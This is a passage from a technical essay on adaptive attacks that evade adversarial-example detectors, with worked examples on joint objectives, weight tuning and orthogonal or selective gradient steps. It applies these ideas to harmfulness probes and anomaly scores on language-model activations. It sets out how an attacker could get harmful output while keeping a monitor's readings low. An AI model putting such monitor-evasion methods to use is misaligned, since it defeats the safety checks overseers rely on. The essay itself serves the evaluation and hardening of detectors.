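Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median value for training images, so the penalty applied until an attacked image looked more typical than half of them. On MNIST, this evaded the detector but raised the average L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attack that ignored it, since 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

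Overshooting on the behaviour term can itself set off a detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes a detector that compares a classifier's logits with and without random noise in the image. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Common attacks push the wrong label's logit as high as possible, and the detector flagged the resulting images partly because the classifier was abnormally confident about them. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The classifier still mislabelled every image, and the detector flagged 17%. When they also accounted for the random noise in their objective, the detector flagged none.

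### Early joint objectives

The PDF attack already had all three parts of a joint objective. The behaviour to preserve was working malware, so Biggio and colleagues only added keywords, because removing content could break the file. They minimised the classifier's score minus a weighted estimate of the density of benign files nearby in feature space. The attack faced no anomaly detector, and the density term was there to keep the search near real benign files, where the classifier's score was more reliable.

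The density term slowed the attack against linear classifiers because it pulled the search off the most direct path, but it helped a lot against neural networks. The networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so an attack that followed the score alone often could not get started, and the density term gave it a direction. A second term can therefore make the first easier to satisfy as well as compete with it.

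Each benign file's contribution to this density term falls off exponentially with distance, so the term's gradient shrinks toward zero far from all of them, where the gradient of M² would be largest. Taking the negative logarithm of the density, as in Carlini and Wagner's penalty, largely restores the gradient there.

### One function for classifier and detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for image classifiers in 2017. One, designed by Gong and colleagues, was a second network trained to separate normal images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it detected attacked images with 98% accuracy when the attack was not designed to evade it.

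To attack both networks together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra label, "attacked". Let Z₁ to Z_N be the original logits, and let D be the detector's raw score, which is positive for images that it flags. The logit of the extra label is

Z_N+1 = (D + 1) × (the largest of Z₁ to Z_N)

Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 1. If D = 0.4, the extra logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, and the merged classifier outputs "attacked". If D = −0.4, the extra logit is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and it outputs the first label. This works as long as the largest original logit is positive. An attack can make the merged classifier output the second label only by giving that label the largest original logit and making D negative, so a single target covers both conditions.

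They then ran their standard attack on the merged function as if it were an ordinary classifier, and it succeeded on every image. The average distortion was 2.31, about 13% higher than the 2.05 for the unprotected classifier. They round this increase to 10%.

The merged function needs no separate weight for the detector. The loss compares the chosen label only with the highest-scoring alternative, so each step counters either another label or the detector, whichever currently scores higher, while a summed loss acts on all its terms at once.

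The same merged function also evaded a detector by Metzen and colleagues, one of the closest of the ten to an activation probe because it reads the classifier's inner layers. Evading it raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible. But the detector was weak to begin with. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of ordinary attacks and flagged 28% of clean images.

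Merging failed against another detector, which switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. It still detected 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's score, which is computed from probabilities and varies too widely in size for any single constant in the loss to work. They replaced the merged function with a loss that favors agreement on the wrong label across many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The new loss represented the same conditions for success with different quantities. Stopping after the first attack would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

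### A loss whose best value is a failure

Even a perfect search can fail if its loss does not match the attack's goal. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although the designers of most had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Several of those earlier attacks used a loss that could reach its best value without the attack succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack.

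Their clearest case is a defence with a separate detector for each label, which scores how well an image fits that label. The system outputs the label with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. A successful attack must give some wrong label the highest score and raise that score above the threshold. The designers' attack simply tried to maximize the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose there are three labels, the first is correct, and the threshold is 2.

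| Scores | Highest wrong score | System's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 (original image) | 1 | first label, correct |
| 8, 6, 5 | 6 | first label, correct |
| 1, 2.5, 0 | 2.5 | second label, wrong |

This attack's loss would rank the second row above the third, although only the third is a success. Raising every score by the same amount can improve the loss without limit while leaving the output unchanged.

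Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label at a time, raised its score until it led the others by a small margin, and only then raised it further to clear the threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, the defence held on 37% of images, down from 55%. Part of that drop may come from trying every wrong label in turn and keeping the best result.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. A behaviour term that measured only the absence of refusal phrases could reach its best value on a useless reply, like most of the replies in the sample that Mishra and colleagues checked.

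Adding terms to a sum also adds ways for it to fail. Another of the thirteen defences checked that an image's label survived random noise and that a further attack could change the label within a few steps. Its designers had tested it with a sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any search could lower all four together, and suspected that the first would dominate the others. Instead of using a sum, they made an image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, blended it with the original in different proportions, and tested the blends directly against both checks. They used more of the mislabelled image if a blend failed the noise check, and less if it was too far from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged nothing.

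### An example with no solution

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b. The harmless activations have mean (0, 0) and spread equally in every direction, so M² = a² + b². The probe flags an activation if a is above 1, the anomaly score flags it if a² + b² is above 9, and the behaviour requires a + b to be at least 4.

| Activation | a + b | Behaviour | Probe | a² + b² | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
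| (1, 3) | 4 | yes | pass | 10 | flag |
| (2, 2) | 4 | yes | flag | 8 | pass |
| (1, 2.83) | 3.83 | no | pass | 9 | pass |

The behaviour is possible under either detector alone. The probe places no limit on b, so a + b can be arbitrarily large. The anomaly score confines the activation to a circle of radius 3, where a + b reaches 4.24 at (2.12, 2.12). But the probe excludes that point because it requires a to be at most 1. Under both constraints, the largest sum is 1 + √8 = 3.83, at the point in the last row. This is too small to produce the behaviour, so the feasible region is empty.

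Now take the joint objective with raw scores and both weights equal to 1:

L = (4 − a − b) + (a − 1) + (a² + b² − 9) = a² + b² − b − 6

The minimum of L is at (0, 0.5), where a + b is only 0.5. The activation there easily passes both detectors but is far from producing the behaviour. Lowering the requirement to a + b ≥ 3.5 would make the problem solvable, for example at (1, 2.5). But this would change L only by a constant, so the minimum would stay at (0, 0.5), though different weights would move it.

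If each term stops at its threshold, the objective becomes

L = max(4 − a − b, 0) + max(a − 1, 0) + max(a² + b² − 9, 0)

With the requirement at 3.5, L is zero at (1, 2.5) and at every other solution. With the requirement at 4, the minimum is 0.17, at (1, 2.83), and the behaviour is still missing even though the total is small. Because all three terms are convex, 0.17 is the lowest possible value, which proves that no solution exists. If a search through a neural network never reaches zero, there is no such proof, because the feasible region may be empty or the search may have missed it.

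## How do the weights and the order of steps change the result?

Even when solutions exist, a joint objective can lead a search away from them. The invented example shows this if the behaviour requires a sum a + b of 3.5 instead of 4. The probe still flags an activation if a is above 1, and the anomaly score still flags it if a² + b² is above 9. Many activations, such as (1, 2.5), now satisfy the behaviour's requirement and avoid both flags.

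### A narrow range of workable weights

Suppose the attacker minimises a sum of raw scores with fixed weights α and β:

L = −(a + b) + α·a + β·(a² + b²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives the only minimum:

a = (1 − α)/(2β) and b = 1/(2β)

With α = 2/3, this becomes a = 1/(6β) and b = 1/(2β), and each condition turns into a limit on β:

- The behaviour needs a + b = 2/(3β) to be at least 3.5, so β can be at most 0.190.
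- The probe needs a = 1/(6β) to be at most 1, so β must be at least 0.167.
- The anomaly score needs a² + b² = 10/(36β²) to be at most 9, so β must be at least 0.176.

All three hold only if β lies between 0.176 and 0.190.

| β | Minimum (a, b) | a + b | a² + b² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (1.11, 3.33) | 4.44 | 12.3 | both detectors flag it |
| 0.17 | (0.98, 2.94) | 3.92 | 9.6 | the anomaly score flags it |
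| 0.18 | (0.93, 2.78) | 3.70 | 8.6 | success |
| 0.20 | (0.83, 2.50) | 3.33 | 6.9 | no behaviour |
| 0.50 | (0.33, 1.00) | 1.33 | 1.1 | no behaviour |

A tester who tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would miss the range and might conclude that nothing can pass both detectors.

With α = 0, no β works. Changing β only moves the minimum along the line a = b, and the probe limits a to at most 1, so a + b is at most 2. A workable β exists only if α is between 0.60 and 0.81, and the range of workable β differs for each α.

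### Why good weights are hard to find

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they train networks to meet fixed requirements. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a weight has no meaning on its own. It only sets how much one quantity counts relative to others, which may have different units.

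Suppose the defender divides both the anomaly score and its threshold by 100. The detector still flags the same activations, but the workable range of β becomes 17.6 to 19.0. Real anomaly and probe scores can easily differ this much in scale. The average of M² over the activations that define μ and Σ equals the number of dimensions, so it was 2 for the four harmless prompts in the first example and would be 1,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A probe score of only 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

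A weight that works for one input may also fail for another. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the best weight for attacks on image classifiers varied by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

The best weight can change during a single search. Carlini and Wagner give a rule of thumb that the best weight for a loss term is roughly 1 divided by the length of its gradient. If the gradient becomes a hundred times shorter during the search, the best weight becomes a hundred times larger. The gradient of M² shrinks like this as an activation approaches the mean. Bryniarski and colleagues note that in the worst case no single weight works throughout a search.

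The directions of the gradients change too. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of an image classifier. They calculated the cosine between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering one of the detector's scores. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. On 1,000 clean images, where an attack starts, the median cosine was −0.03, so the two goals were nearly independent. On 1,000 images that an attack had already made the classifier mislabel, the median was −0.76 and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of them, so the goals conflicted strongly.

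### Wasted effort

An attack on an image classifier usually has a budget, a limit on how far each pixel may change. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that weighted sums often spend this budget badly. They call the problem perturbation waste. If an attack succeeds when c₁ ≤ 0 and c₂ ≤ 0, it has wasted effort when one condition holds with room to spare while the other still fails:

c₁ < −m and c₂ > 0, for some margin m > 0

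In the last row of the table above, for example, the anomaly score is 1.1, far below its threshold of 9, but a + b is only 1.33. Moving further from the mean would bring the behaviour closer without setting off either detector, but the objective discourages this because it rewards a lower anomaly score even below the threshold.

Waste can also occur within a single loss if it combines two terms. A common loss for attacking classifiers is the difference between the logit of the correct label and the highest logit of any other label. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that on some defended classifiers, the gradient of one logit was much larger than the other's and dominated the search. On four of them, an attack that only raised the highest wrong logit was stronger than an attack on the full difference, which showed that these classifiers were less robust than they had looked.

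### Searching over weights

The simplest way to choose a weight is to try many. Carlini and Wagner's standard attack uses binary search to find the constant that multiplies its misclassification loss. The attack fails to change the label if the constant is too small, and changes the image more than necessary if it is too large.

Binary search takes little compute when each trial is an attack on one small image. It takes much more when each trial is long or when several weights depend on each other. Ramirez and colleagues describe researchers who needed seven full training runs to find a weight that produced a network with at least half of its parameters set to zero.

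Sometimes no weight gives the solution, as with input Z in the earlier example. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous case, where the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. The weighted version minimises cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, its minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For every c above 1, its minimum is at x = 0, where cos x is as large as possible. The result jumps from one extreme to the other at c = 1, so even an infinitely fine sweep over c would miss the solution.

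### Weights that adapt

Another remedy is to adjust the weights during the search, raising a weight while its condition fails and lowering it while the condition holds with room to spare. In the invented example, the updates after each step would be

α ← max(α + η·(a − 1), 0)

β ← max(β + η·(a² + b² − 9), 0)

where η is a small step size. The attacker now chooses thresholds, which have a clear meaning, and the search finds the weights. Here they settle at α = 0.65 and β = 0.177. The activation is then (1, 2.83), exactly at both thresholds, and a + b is 3.83, comfortably above 3.5.

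This method can find solutions that fixed weights miss. Ramirez and colleagues used it to solve the cosine problem, but only after damping the updates strongly enough. Rony and colleagues had a similar difficulty with an image attack that used an adaptive weight on misclassification. On one handwritten digit, the weight kept jumping to high values, which made the attack change the image more than necessary. Averaging the weight over recent steps reduced the final change from 2.13 to 1.71.

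### Working only on the unmet condition

Penalties that stop at the threshold remove the reward for overshooting, but the search still sums the gradients of all unmet conditions. If one gradient is much larger than the others, it determines the search direction.

Bryniarski and colleagues use a method they call selective gradient descent, which follows one gradient at each step instead of adding the two. If the classifier does not yet give the image the chosen wrong label, the next step lowers only the classifier's loss. Otherwise, it lowers only the detector's score. Because each step uses only one loss, the relative scale of the two losses does not affect its direction.

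However, each step can undo the previous one. Suppose the search in the invented example starts at (0, 0) and each move follows the gradient of one unmet condition until that condition just holds.

| Move | Activation | a + b | Unmet condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | behaviour |
| Raise a + b | (1.75, 1.75) | 3.5 | probe |
| Lower a | (1, 1.75) | 2.75 | behaviour |
| Raise a + b | (1.375, 2.125) | 3.5 | probe |
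| Lower a | (1, 2.125) | 3.125 | behaviour |
| Raise a + b | (1.1875, 2.3125) | 3.5 | probe |
| Lower a | (1, 2.3125) | 3.3125 | behaviour |

Each time the search satisfies the probe, a + b drops below 3.5 again. The shortfall halves each round, from 0.75 to 0.375 to 0.1875, so the search approaches (1, 2.5) without reaching it. An attack with few steps might stop too early.

### Removing the conflicting part of a step

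The search would do better to raise a + b without raising a. It can do this by removing from one gradient its component along the other. For gradients g₁ and g₂, the result is

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖² is the squared length of g₂. The new direction is at right angles to g₂, so a very small step along it leaves the second loss almost unchanged.

Take g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −6 + 1 = −5, and ‖g₂‖² is 4 + 1 = 5, so

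g₁′ = (3, 1) − (−5/5)(−2, 1) = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

The dot product of (1, 2) with g₂ is −2 + 2 = 0, so a small step against (1, 2) leaves the second loss unchanged. If the step has size η, it lowers the first loss by 5η. The same step size against g₁ would lower the first loss by 10η but raise the second by 5η. By stepping against (1, 2), the attacker gives up half the progress on the first loss to avoid raising the second.

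The result is also a weighted sum of the two gradients, with a weight on g₂ that the formula recalculates at every step. Here that weight is 1. If the detector's score were doubled, g₂ would be (−4, 2), the formula would give a weight of 0.5, and the result would again be (1, 2). A fixed weight of 1 would instead give (3, 1) + (−4, 2) = (−1, 3), which is at right angles to g₁, so it makes no progress on the first loss.

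In the invented example, this method avoids the slow approach. At (1, 1.75), the direction that raises a + b fastest is (1, 1). Removing the component along the gradient of the probe's score, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1). The search therefore goes straight up and reaches (1, 2.5) in one move.

The idea was already used to train one network on several tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) applies the formula only when the cosine between two gradients is negative. Bryniarski and colleagues apply it at every step and call their method orthogonal gradient descent. Applying it when the cosine is positive discards a component that would have helped with both goals.

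(The formula is easy to get wrong. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, prints ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ in the denominator, which is correct only if both gradients have the same length. In the example above it would give roughly (1.59, 1.71), and a step against that direction would still raise the second loss.)

With three or more terms, removing conflicts one at a time can bring back an earlier one. Take g₁ = (−1, −1), g₂ = (1, 0) and g₃ = (−1, 1). Removing the conflict with g₂ from g₁ gives (0, −1). Removing the conflict with g₃ then gives (−0.5, −0.5), which conflicts with g₂ again. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) solves this by removing everything that lies along any combination of the other gradients. In two dimensions that can leave nothing, as it does here. According to *Conflict-Averse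 Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), removing conflicts one at a time works well only if the order is random, which suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right.

### The honeypot defence

The best-known test of these methods involved the trapdoor defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019). They trained image classifiers to give a chosen label to any image containing a certain pattern of pixels, called a trapdoor. They expected attacks that search for that label to produce activations similar to the trapdoor's. The detector therefore compares each new image's activations with the average for images containing the trapdoor, and flags the image if the cosine similarity is too high. Against six standard attacks on four image datasets, it detected at least 94% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate.

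Carlini attacked the defense in 2020 with full access to the classifier and the detector. His first attempt used a weighted sum of a misclassification loss and the detector's cosine similarity. A weight of 5 on the detector term was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 worked, reducing the detector's AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had already tried a weighted sum of the same form without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

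Carlini then alternated between the two goals. When the classifier already mislabelled the image, the next step lowered the detector's score. Otherwise, the step pushed the image toward a wrong label, with the component along the detector's gradient removed. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.02, and it caught none of the attacked images at a 10% false positive rate. The attack took two and a half hours, including the time to read the code.

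This is the clearest evidence that the order of steps matters, because the AUROC fell from 0.46 to 0.02 with the same defence and budget. But a well-chosen weight had already caused most of the total loss in detection performance.

Carlini also worked with Shan and colleagues on attacks for the final version of their paper. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the trapdoor succeeded nearly 90% of the time. The success rate fell to about 40% when the detector compared only a random 5% of the activations, a mitigation that Shan and colleagues called preliminary.

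### Four detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both of their methods on the honeypot defence, which by then included random sampling of activations, and on three other published detectors for image classifiers. One, Dense Layer Analysis, is a small network that takes a classifier's activations as input, much like a harmfulness probe. Another compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that receives a transformed image. The last checks for unusual statistics in neighbouring pixels.

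The attack on each image aimed for a wrong label chosen at random. An attempt succeeded if the classifier output that label and the detector did not flag the image, so the success rate is a joint success rate. The table gives the results at a 5% false positive rate, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 1% of its range.

| Detector | Earlier reported success | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
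|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Second network | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

When each pixel could change by about 3% of its range, every attack in the table succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

These numbers settled the question for the four detectors, but they overstate the effect of the step rule. The earlier figures came from other researchers' attacks, and the 2% for the honeypot is close to what standard attacks, unaware of the detector, had achieved. Much of the rise to 100% probably comes from attacking the detector at all. Bryniarski and colleagues do not compare their methods with a weighted sum whose weight they had tuned equally carefully. (For the pixel-statistics detector, they also replaced the original classifier with a neural network of their own, because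 the original had no usable gradient.)

Neither method was better in every case. On Dense Layer Analysis, selective steps succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal ones. On the honeypot, the two were almost equal at a 5% false positive rate, but at a 50% rate, orthogonal steps succeeded 93% of the time and selective steps 50.5%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack to new defences without understanding why it works.

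### How researchers report weights now

The results from 2020 and 2021 concern old detectors for small image classifiers, but they influenced how researchers now test new detectors. For example, Yun and colleagues report both a weight sweep and an attack with orthogonal steps on their own detector.

That detector combines two scores, which Yun and colleagues fit to harmless images only. The first is high when an attempt to reconstruct a classifier's earlier activations from its last ones fails badly, especially at a few layers. The second measures how much the classifier's output changes under slight transformations of the image, relative to how much its inner activations change. To put the scores on a common scale, they convert each one to its position among the scores of harmless images, then square the results and add them.

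The attack minimises the detector's combined score, times a weight, minus the classifier's loss. Yun and colleagues ran it five times at each of three weights on CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of about 3% of the range per pixel, and gave results at ten false positive rates. They report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the joint success rate. Converted to joint success rates, some of the results are:

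| Weight on the detector | 5% false positives | 25% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 45.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 48.8% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 55.5% | 31.5% |
| Orthogonal steps, no weight | 66.3% | not reported | 19.2% |

The weight mattered little at a 5% false positive rate, where results at a weight of 1 also varied between runs by a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. It mattered more at lower rates. The largest weight worked best at every false positive rate, so the sweep didn't go high enough to show which weight makes the attack strongest. A weight of 2 or 4 might have done better.

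The plain weighted sum also beat orthogonal steps at both false positive rates where Yun and colleagues tested orthogonal steps, whereas Carlini found the reverse for the honeypot. Yun and colleagues did not set out to compare the two rules, and other settings may have contributed to the difference. Still, a tester who used only orthogonal steps would have underestimated the joint success rate by 13 points at a 5% false positive rate.

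Yun and colleagues also tried attacks that lower only one of the detector's two scores, which amounts to giving the other a weight of zero. A zero weight on the probe made success impossible in the invented example, but in their experiments, at a 50% false positive rate, a zero weight reduced the joint success rate against the combined detector only from 31.5% to 27% or 28%. The median cosine between the gradients of the two scores was close to zero on attacked images, so lowering one score did not systematically raise the other.

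In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept both weights at 1 in every experiment. They tested a detector adapted from one image classifier to another, using four attacks on the classifier and detector together, on three datasets. Under attack, the classifier was right only 9% of the time, but the detector still had an average AUROC of 0.877. The attacks nearly always fooled the classifier but often failed to evade the detector. Either a robust detector or too small a weight would produce this pattern, and results at one setting are not enough to tell which was responsible.

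### What a better search cannot do

All of these methods search for points in the feasible region, and none of them can enlarge it. If the invented behaviour again requires a + b to be at least 4, every method fails. No fixed weights work, and adaptive weights still settle at (1, 2.83), where a + b is only 3.83. Selective steps cycle, because repairing one condition breaks another. Orthogonal steps stop at (1, 2.83), because the gradients of the two detectors, (1, 0) and (2, 5.66), span the plane, so removing both from the direction (1, 1) leaves no direction to move in.

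In a real network, such a halt means only that no very small step from that point improves one condition without worsening another. A search from a different starting point might still succeed.

A better search cannot fix an attack that optimises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues found such a loss in an attack on a defence that uses a separate detector for each label.

Changing the classifier can matter far more than changing the weights. Yun and colleagues repeated their sweep on a classifier trained to resist attacked images, using the same detector design, three weights and limit on pixel changes. At a 5% false positive rate, the joint success rate was 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 77% to 79% for the ordinary classifier. The small difference between weights suggests that tuning within this range would not have helped much. The results do not show whether the other 93% of images had no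 solution or had solutions that this kind of search could not find.

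## Why can one input often satisfy every condition at once?

In the invented example, no activation could produce the behaviour and pass both detectors once the behaviour required a + b to be at least 4. No search could find such an activation, but adding a third coordinate can make one possible. Suppose each activation also has a number c, the behaviour requires a + b + c to be at least 4, and the anomaly score is a² + b² + c². The thresholds stay the same: the probe flags an activation if a is above 1, and the anomaly score flags it if the sum of squares is above 9.

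The point (1, 1.5, 1.5) now meets every condition. Its coordinates add up to 4, a is exactly 1, and its anomaly score is 1 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 5.5. The conditions leave some slack, since (1, 2, 2) also passes both detectors and has a sum of 5.

The table gives the largest sum that an activation can reach as the number of coordinates grows.

| Coordinates | Limited by the anomaly score alone | Limited by both detectors |
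|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.24 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 6.71 | 6.66 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

With nine or more coordinates, the probe doesn't change the best activation. That activation spreads the sum evenly over all the coordinates, so each, including a, is at most 1.

The new coordinates help the attacker only if the behaviour depends on them. If the behaviour still required a + b to be at least 4, c would not help, and the largest possible a + b would remain 3.83 however many coordinates the activation had.

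### Counting conditions against dimensions

Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, so two equations in three dimensions usually leave a line. Activations in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so three equations would usually leave a set with 4,093 dimensions. The conditions in a joint objective are inequalities, which are easier to meet than equations.

This count is misleading if the conditions conflict. Suppose the behaviour requires movement along a direction v, and the probe reads a direction w at an angle θ to v. An attacker can leave the probe's score unchanged by moving orthogonally to w, but each unit of movement then yields sin θ times as much progress as moving straight along v. The attacker keeps 99.5% of the progress when cos θ is 0.1, 44% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 1.

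The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude. Directions in a trained model are not random, so their cosines can be much larger, and some defences try to increase them. But a linear probe alone becomes a serious obstacle only when v and w nearly coincide.

The anomaly score limits an activation's total distance from the mean but doesn't block any particular direction, so its strength depends on how much distance it allows.

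### Slack in a high-dimensional distance

Suppose that harmless activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and standard deviation 1). M² is then the sum of the 4,096 squared coordinates. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so M² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5. A threshold of about 4,310 flags 1% of harmless activations.

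An activation with an average M² is therefore about 214 below the threshold. Shifting one of its coordinates from 0 to t raises M² by t², so an attacker can shift that coordinate by up to √214 ≈ 14.6 standard deviations before the detector flags the activation. Harmless activations almost never lie that far out along any one coordinate.

| Coordinates | Average M² | 1% threshold | Largest unflagged shift |
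|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 30.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 135.8 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,107 | 10.3 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,310 | 14.6 |

For large numbers of coordinates, the largest shift grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of coordinates. This shift is the square root of the gap between the average M² and the threshold. The gap is about 2.3 standard deviations of M², and the standard deviation grows as the square root of the number of coordinates.

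Activations that start with an above-average M² can shift less before the detector flags them. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 14.6 would cause it to flag about half of all harmless activations. A shift of 10 would cause it to flag about 11%, and a shift of 5 about 2%, barely more than the 1% it flags without any shift. A detector that read only the shifted coordinate, also with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag about 99% of activations shifted by 5. A probe has this advantage if it reads the right direction, but an anomaly score lacks it because it covers every direction.

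The allowance applies to the whole displacement, so shifting every coordinate by only 0.23 standard deviations uses as much of the allowance as shifting one coordinate by 14.6. This may be why the Swahili conversations in the MOOD benchmark so reliably score as anomalous, since a new language probably changes many coordinates. An attacker has to avoid such side effects and use the allowance on directions that help.

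### How real activations differ

The calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, that the defender knows their true mean and covariance, and that the attacker can change one coordinate without changing the others. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real activations.

The attacker would have more room if the overall size of the activations also varied from prompt to prompt. If that size had a standard deviation of 10%, M² would vary much more between harmless prompts, the 1% threshold would rise to about 6,200, and the largest unflagged shift would be about 45 standard deviations. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix has a similar effect, because correlated coordinates tend to be large together.

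Other departures favour the defender. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained image classifiers whose activations had 384 numbers. Between 6 and 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variance, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. M² rescales each direction by its spread, so the remaining directions still count fully, but an attacker can't move far along them without being flagged. With 29 leading directions, the typical standard deviation along a leading direction is about 15 times that along one of the other 355. The largest unflagged shift in 384 dimensions is 8.2 standard deviations. Along one of those 355 directions, that is about half the length of one standard deviation along a leading direction, which may be too little to change what the model does.

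A defender could score only the 15 directions with the most variance, which would cut the largest shift along them to 3.9 standard deviations. The detector would then be blind to all the others. (These figures come from a small image model, and the spread in a large language model may look different.)

### Directions that the model does not need

The model may be able to produce an answer without using the direction that a probe reads. If so, an attacker can lower the probe's score and still get the answer. The best evidence on this concerns how models represent harmfulness and refusal.

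*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the two positions that Mishra and colleagues later used, the end of the instruction and the end of the whole prompt. Activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. So a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

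Zhao and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the clusters in a forum post about the work. The activations at the end of the prompt might also encode harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged the requests it wrongly accepted. To distinguish between these explanations, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse the original request. But pushing along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to the appended question from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no.

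Later work mostly supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a 2026 study of a multilingual model, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the change that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. By the sine formula, an attacker could make 99.5% of the progress against refusal without changing the harmfulness reading. *HARC* (2026) found that the gap between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B was largest in late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read harmfulness in base models, before they are trained to follow instructions, and that the refusal signal is stronger after that training. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) makes a weaker claim, calling the two representations "partially distinct".

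The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps a defender against attackers who don't know about the probe. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so a well-placed probe could still catch them. An attacker who knows about the probe would have to lower both signals. The separation suggests that lowering one doesn't necessarily raise the other, but the attack would still fail if the model needed the harmfulness signal to write a harmful answer.

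There is some evidence that language models recognise and produce harmful content using largely separate weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched three Llama and Qwen models for weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, but the models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights behind recognising, explaining, refusing and producing harmful content formed four sets with little overlap. Removing the weights for either refusal or harmful answers left the other ability intact.

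This makes it plausible that a model could write a harmful answer while its activations showed little sign of harm, but it is far from proof. Orgad and colleagues changed the model's weights, which an attacker with only a prompt cannot do. They also point out that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since the rest of the mechanism is shared with ordinary language. A model also has to represent the subject of a request somewhere in order to answer it, and another probe could read that representation.

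Adding probes is reasonable because the harmfulness direction may differ between kinds of harm, as Zhao and colleagues found. Each probe adds a condition, but a handful of conditions is still small compared with thousands of dimensions.

### Superposition

The number of dimensions does not explain why small changes to an input can move a network's readings so far. One proposed explanation is superposition. Networks seem to represent many more concepts, or features, than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading of feature j is

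aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i

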